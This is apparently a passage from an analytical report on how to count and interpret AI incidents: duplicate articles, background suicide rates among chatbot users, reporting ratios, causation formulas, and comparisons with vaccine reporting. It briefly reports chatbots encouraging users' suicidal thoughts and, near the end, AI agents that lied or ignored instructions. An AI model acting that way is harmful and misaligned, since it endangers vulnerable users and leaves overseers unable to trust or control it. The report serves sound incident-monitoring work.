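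The 61 cases mentioned in the abstract of Chung and colleagues' paper must be articles, since there were only 36 cases. Counting articles is appropriate for studying wording, because two newspapers can describe the same death differently, but it can't give the number of deaths, because several articles can cover the same one. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles, but if ten of those covered the same teenager, the 35 would describe at most 26 people. For the same reason, although 19 of 21 articles about minors reported a death, it doesn't follow that 90% of the minors died. Chung and colleagues warn against using their percentages to estimate risk.

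The articles would also be a poor basis for rating the cases. Only 4 of the 71 explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, so an assessor who relied on the articles would often have no other cause to consider.

Duplicate entries can create the appearance of a trend. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's automated monitor for US incidents in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the risk, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of entries rose almost tenfold, but four individual cases are too few to establish a trend.

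A single entry can also represent thousands of people. In the AI Incident Database, the same search found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the 12 entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

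Entries about the same event may disagree on whether AI was involved. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has two entries from 30 October 2026 that discuss a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One concludes that AI directly contributed to the harm. The other, about a warning from Elon Musk, attributes the hack to human attackers "with no AI involvement". An analyst should count the theft once and record both conclusions.

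Drug safety researchers face the same choice of what to count. Lopez and colleagues assessed 215 US reports containing 1,562 drug-event pairs, or about seven per report. Either number is a legitimate count, as long as the reader knows which one it is. For disputed deaths, the clearest unit is usually the person who died.

### Deaths to expect if AI had no effect

Even a count of distinct deaths among chatbot users needs a baseline. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at roughly the world average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year. About 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect.

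The number of users is realistic. According to figures gathered by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT alone had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, up from 140 million in January 2024. The suicide rate is less certain, because rates vary widely by country, age and sex, and chatbot users are not a random sample of the world's population. But whatever the rate, this growth in users greatly increases the expected number of suicides among them. At 9 per 100,000 a year, the expected annual number among ChatGPT's weekly users would have risen from about 12,600 to 76,500 over that period, even if nobody's risk had changed.

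For a product that people use every day, timing alone proves little. It can rule out a contribution from the chatbot if the harm came before the first use. It can support one if deaths cluster in a way the background rate doesn't predict, for example in the first month of use. Even then, people may have started using the chatbot because they were already in crisis.

Changes to the model are more informative, since a company can make them for all its users at once, whatever state they are in. If suicides rose among one chatbot's users just after such a change, and not among users of other chatbots, it would be hard to blame the rise on the users' earlier illnesses. But the lack of a visible rise would not show that the chatbot had caused no deaths. A 1% increase on 90,000 deaths a year would be 900 more, a terrible harm that changes in who uses the product could easily hide.

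Background rates can also be misused to dismiss individual cases. The figure of 90,000 is an estimate of how many people would die after using a chatbot, not how many would die after a chatbot encouraged them. To judge whether encouragement matters, researchers would need to know how often chatbots encourage suicidal people who survive. According to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million users, that would be about 1.3 million people a week. Comparing outcomes for those who received better and worse replies would be far more useful than counting total deaths, but it would require the companies' logs.

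### Comparing shares of reports

Drug safety analysts often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of one product's reports that mention a particular harm, divided by the share for all other products. Suppose a database has 200 reports about companion chatbots, 30 of them about self-harm, and 1,800 reports about other AI systems, 60 of them about self-harm:

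PRR = (30 / 200) / (60 / 1,800) = 15% / 3.3% = 4.5

Self-harm is 4.5 times as common among reports about companion chatbots as among the other reports. The calculation doesn't include the number of users, so it doesn't show that companion chatbots are 4.5 times as likely to lead to self-harm.

The ratio can change a great deal while the danger stays the same:

- If a lawsuit prompts 30 more people to report self-harm involving companion chatbots, the ratio rises to 7.8.
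- If 200 people complain about their companion chatbots' rude replies, it falls to 2.25.
- If one general-purpose chatbot accounts for 300 of the other 1,800 reports and 50 of the 60 about self-harm, leaving it out of the comparison raises the ratio to 22.5.

The choice of comparison matters especially for AI, because "other AI systems" could include licence-plate readers and warehouse robots, which people would rarely associate with self-harm. Other chatbots would be a fairer comparison. Even then, a high ratio is best treated as a reason to read those reports first and investigate, and a low ratio is not evidence of safety.

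### From a relative risk to a probability of causation

A study that follows users and similar non-users can provide a relative risk (RR), which is how many times as often the harm occurs among users. Courts and compensation schemes sometimes convert it into a probability of causation:

probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

A relative risk of 1.5 gives 33%, and a relative risk of 4 gives 75%. A relative risk of 2 gives 50%, which is why some US courts have treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for "more likely than not". The formula doesn't apply to a PRR, because a PRR does not measure risk. Entering a PRR of 4.5 would give 78%, but that result would be meaningless.

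The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected that the formula gives the share of excess cases, which can be much smaller than the share of cases to which the exposure contributed. Suppose that 30 of 100,000 heavy chatbot users have a breakdown in a year, compared with 20 of 100,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. The relative risk is 1.5, and 10 of the 30 breakdowns are excess cases. But the chatbot may also have hastened some of the other 20. If 15 of those users would otherwise have had their breakdowns a few months later in the same year, the yearly totals would be the same, but the chatbot would have contributed to 25 of the 30 breakdowns, or 83%.

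Benefits can hide harms in the same way. If chatbots prevented 10 breakdowns and caused 20 others, the totals would again be 30 and 20, although chatbots had caused two-thirds of the users' breakdowns. A relative risk of 1 could mean that chatbots do nothing, or that they harm as many people as they help. The second is realistic for a product that sometimes encourages suicide and sometimes persuades suicidal people to seek help.

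If the comparison is fair, the formula gives a minimum for the share of cases to which the system contributed. But a fair comparison would be hard to make for heavy chatbot users, because illness can lead people to use chatbots more. If the heavy users were more ill to begin with, the calculated minimum could be higher than the true share.

### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

When causes work together, the shares of cases attributed to each can add up to more than 100%. The table gives invented yearly rates of breakdown per 10,000 people.

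| | No depression | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Light or no chatbot use | 1 | 5 |
| Heavy chatbot use | 2 | 20 |

Depressed heavy chatbot users had 20 breakdowns. Without heavy use, they would have had 5, so 15 of the 20 (75%) are attributable to heavy use. Without depression, they would have had 2, so 18 (90%) are attributable to depression. The shares add up to 165% because many of the breakdowns needed both causes and are counted under each.

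If an analyst scaled these shares down to 45% and 55% to fit a pie chart, the company could accurately quote the chart as attributing less than half of the breakdowns to its product, even though 75% of them would not have happened without heavy use. An incident database that counts roles such as wrong output and overreliance should likewise let the percentages add up to more than 100 and explain why.

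### How people misread vaccine reports

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports of any health problem after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. During the COVID-19 campaign, healthcare providers had to report deaths after vaccination regardless of the cause. By early May 2021, after more than 245 million doses, VAERS had received 4,178 reports of deaths, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some commentators and many social media users presented totals like this as the number of people the vaccines had killed.

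The mistake is clear from a rough background death rate. Well over 100 million Americans had received at least one dose by then. At a death rate of 1% a year, about 2,700 people in a group of 100 million die every day. Thousands of people were therefore bound to die by coincidence after vaccination, and most of those deaths must not have been reported to VAERS.

VAERS also helped detect a real danger. In April 2021, US authorities recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets among nearly seven million doses. The CDC later attributed nine deaths to this condition. Six reports were enough because the condition was so unusual that coincidence was a poor explanation. Suicide is much more common, so a few suicides among chatbot users can't signal a danger in the same way without evidence about what the chatbots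 wrote.

Because most events go unreported, people sometimes multiply the number of reports to compensate. If only one in ten AI contributions reached the database of 100 cases, the expected 37.7 contributions in it would represent 377. But nobody knows the right multiplier for AI, and it surely differs between harms. A teenager's death that leads to a lawsuit is far more likely to be reported than depression that slowly worsens. Multiplying also magnifies any error in the original count.

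Under-reporting is still a serious problem, especially among companies that fear lawsuits. Many of them collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would leave the incidents out of public counts.

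### The rise in recorded AI incidents

The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose 55% in 2025, to 362. Journalists treat such figures as a sign of growing danger. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, then cited the database's growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that can raise an incident total: more harm per use, more use, and a greater tendency to notice and report harm. The total of 362 doesn't show how much each contributed. It also isn't divided into confidence tiers, so readers can't tell whether cases in which the system's contribution is well supported grew as fast as those in which it is only alleged.

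Greater use could explain much of the rise in recorded incidents. Weekly users of ChatGPT, the best-known AI product, nearly tripled during 2025, outpacing the growth in recorded incidents. This doesn't show that AI became safer, because people may have become less likely to report each harm, and journalists may have lost interest in incidents that no longer seemed new.

The kinds of incident changed too. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker page attributed 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across all years. Most incidents in that group involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Much of the recent growth may therefore have come from people using AI to deceive others, which would make it weak evidence about whether chatbots are making more people ill.

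Late reports probably make the rise look smaller than it was. Stanford HAI notes that the totals for earlier years keep changing as editors add incidents. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving cars. The most recent year is therefore usually the least complete, and 2025 may still gain more entries than 2024 will.

The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says the available data shows an "exponential increase" in incidents, while its monitor page says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news grew faster than incident reports. But the share of news is a poor measure of risk, because more articles about new models would lower it without preventing any harm.

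Journalists can also give an informal judgement more authority than it deserves. Abraham and colleagues describe an AI Incident Database blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". They treat this as a warning to make such statements carefully. McGregor, a co-author of the paper, also lists the Guardian's coverage among the database's achievements.

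Rates per use would be much more informative than incident counts. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming more widespread but safer per mile. Researchers can calculate this rate in California because companies have to report both collisions and the miles their cars drive.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a similar rate for chatbots and self-harm in the US. They estimated that users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in an estimated 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad responses rose by about 70%, while their share of the conversations fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers call this trend "mitigating", but the probability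 of that label under their model is only 58.6%.

This is a sensible way to separate use from danger, but the figures are rough. The researchers assumed that OpenAI's data applied to every chatbot, including companion products with different safeguards and younger users. The falling share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's own tests on "challenging" conversations, so the share in ordinary conversations may be lower. The estimate suggests that chatbots were responding better, but a bad response doesn't necessarily cause an injury, so the estimate can't show whether fewer users per million were harmed.

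The near-doubling that the Loss of Control Observatory recorded between June and July 2026 needs the same scrutiny. According to The News International, its count includes systems that lied or ignored instructions, and many such episodes may have harmed nobody. The use of AI agents probably didn't double in a month, so greater use alone is unlikely to explain the rise. More attention to incidents might explain it, since the Hugging Face break-in became public that month, but the systems may also have behaved worse. To find out, researchers would need the number of distinct episodes, their severity, and how many tasks agents carried out in each month.

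The OECD's incident monitor lists the observatory's count as a separate incident. The entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), is based on news coverage of the observatory's figures. Anyone who added the observatory's July total to the monitor's would count those episodes once individually and again as a group.
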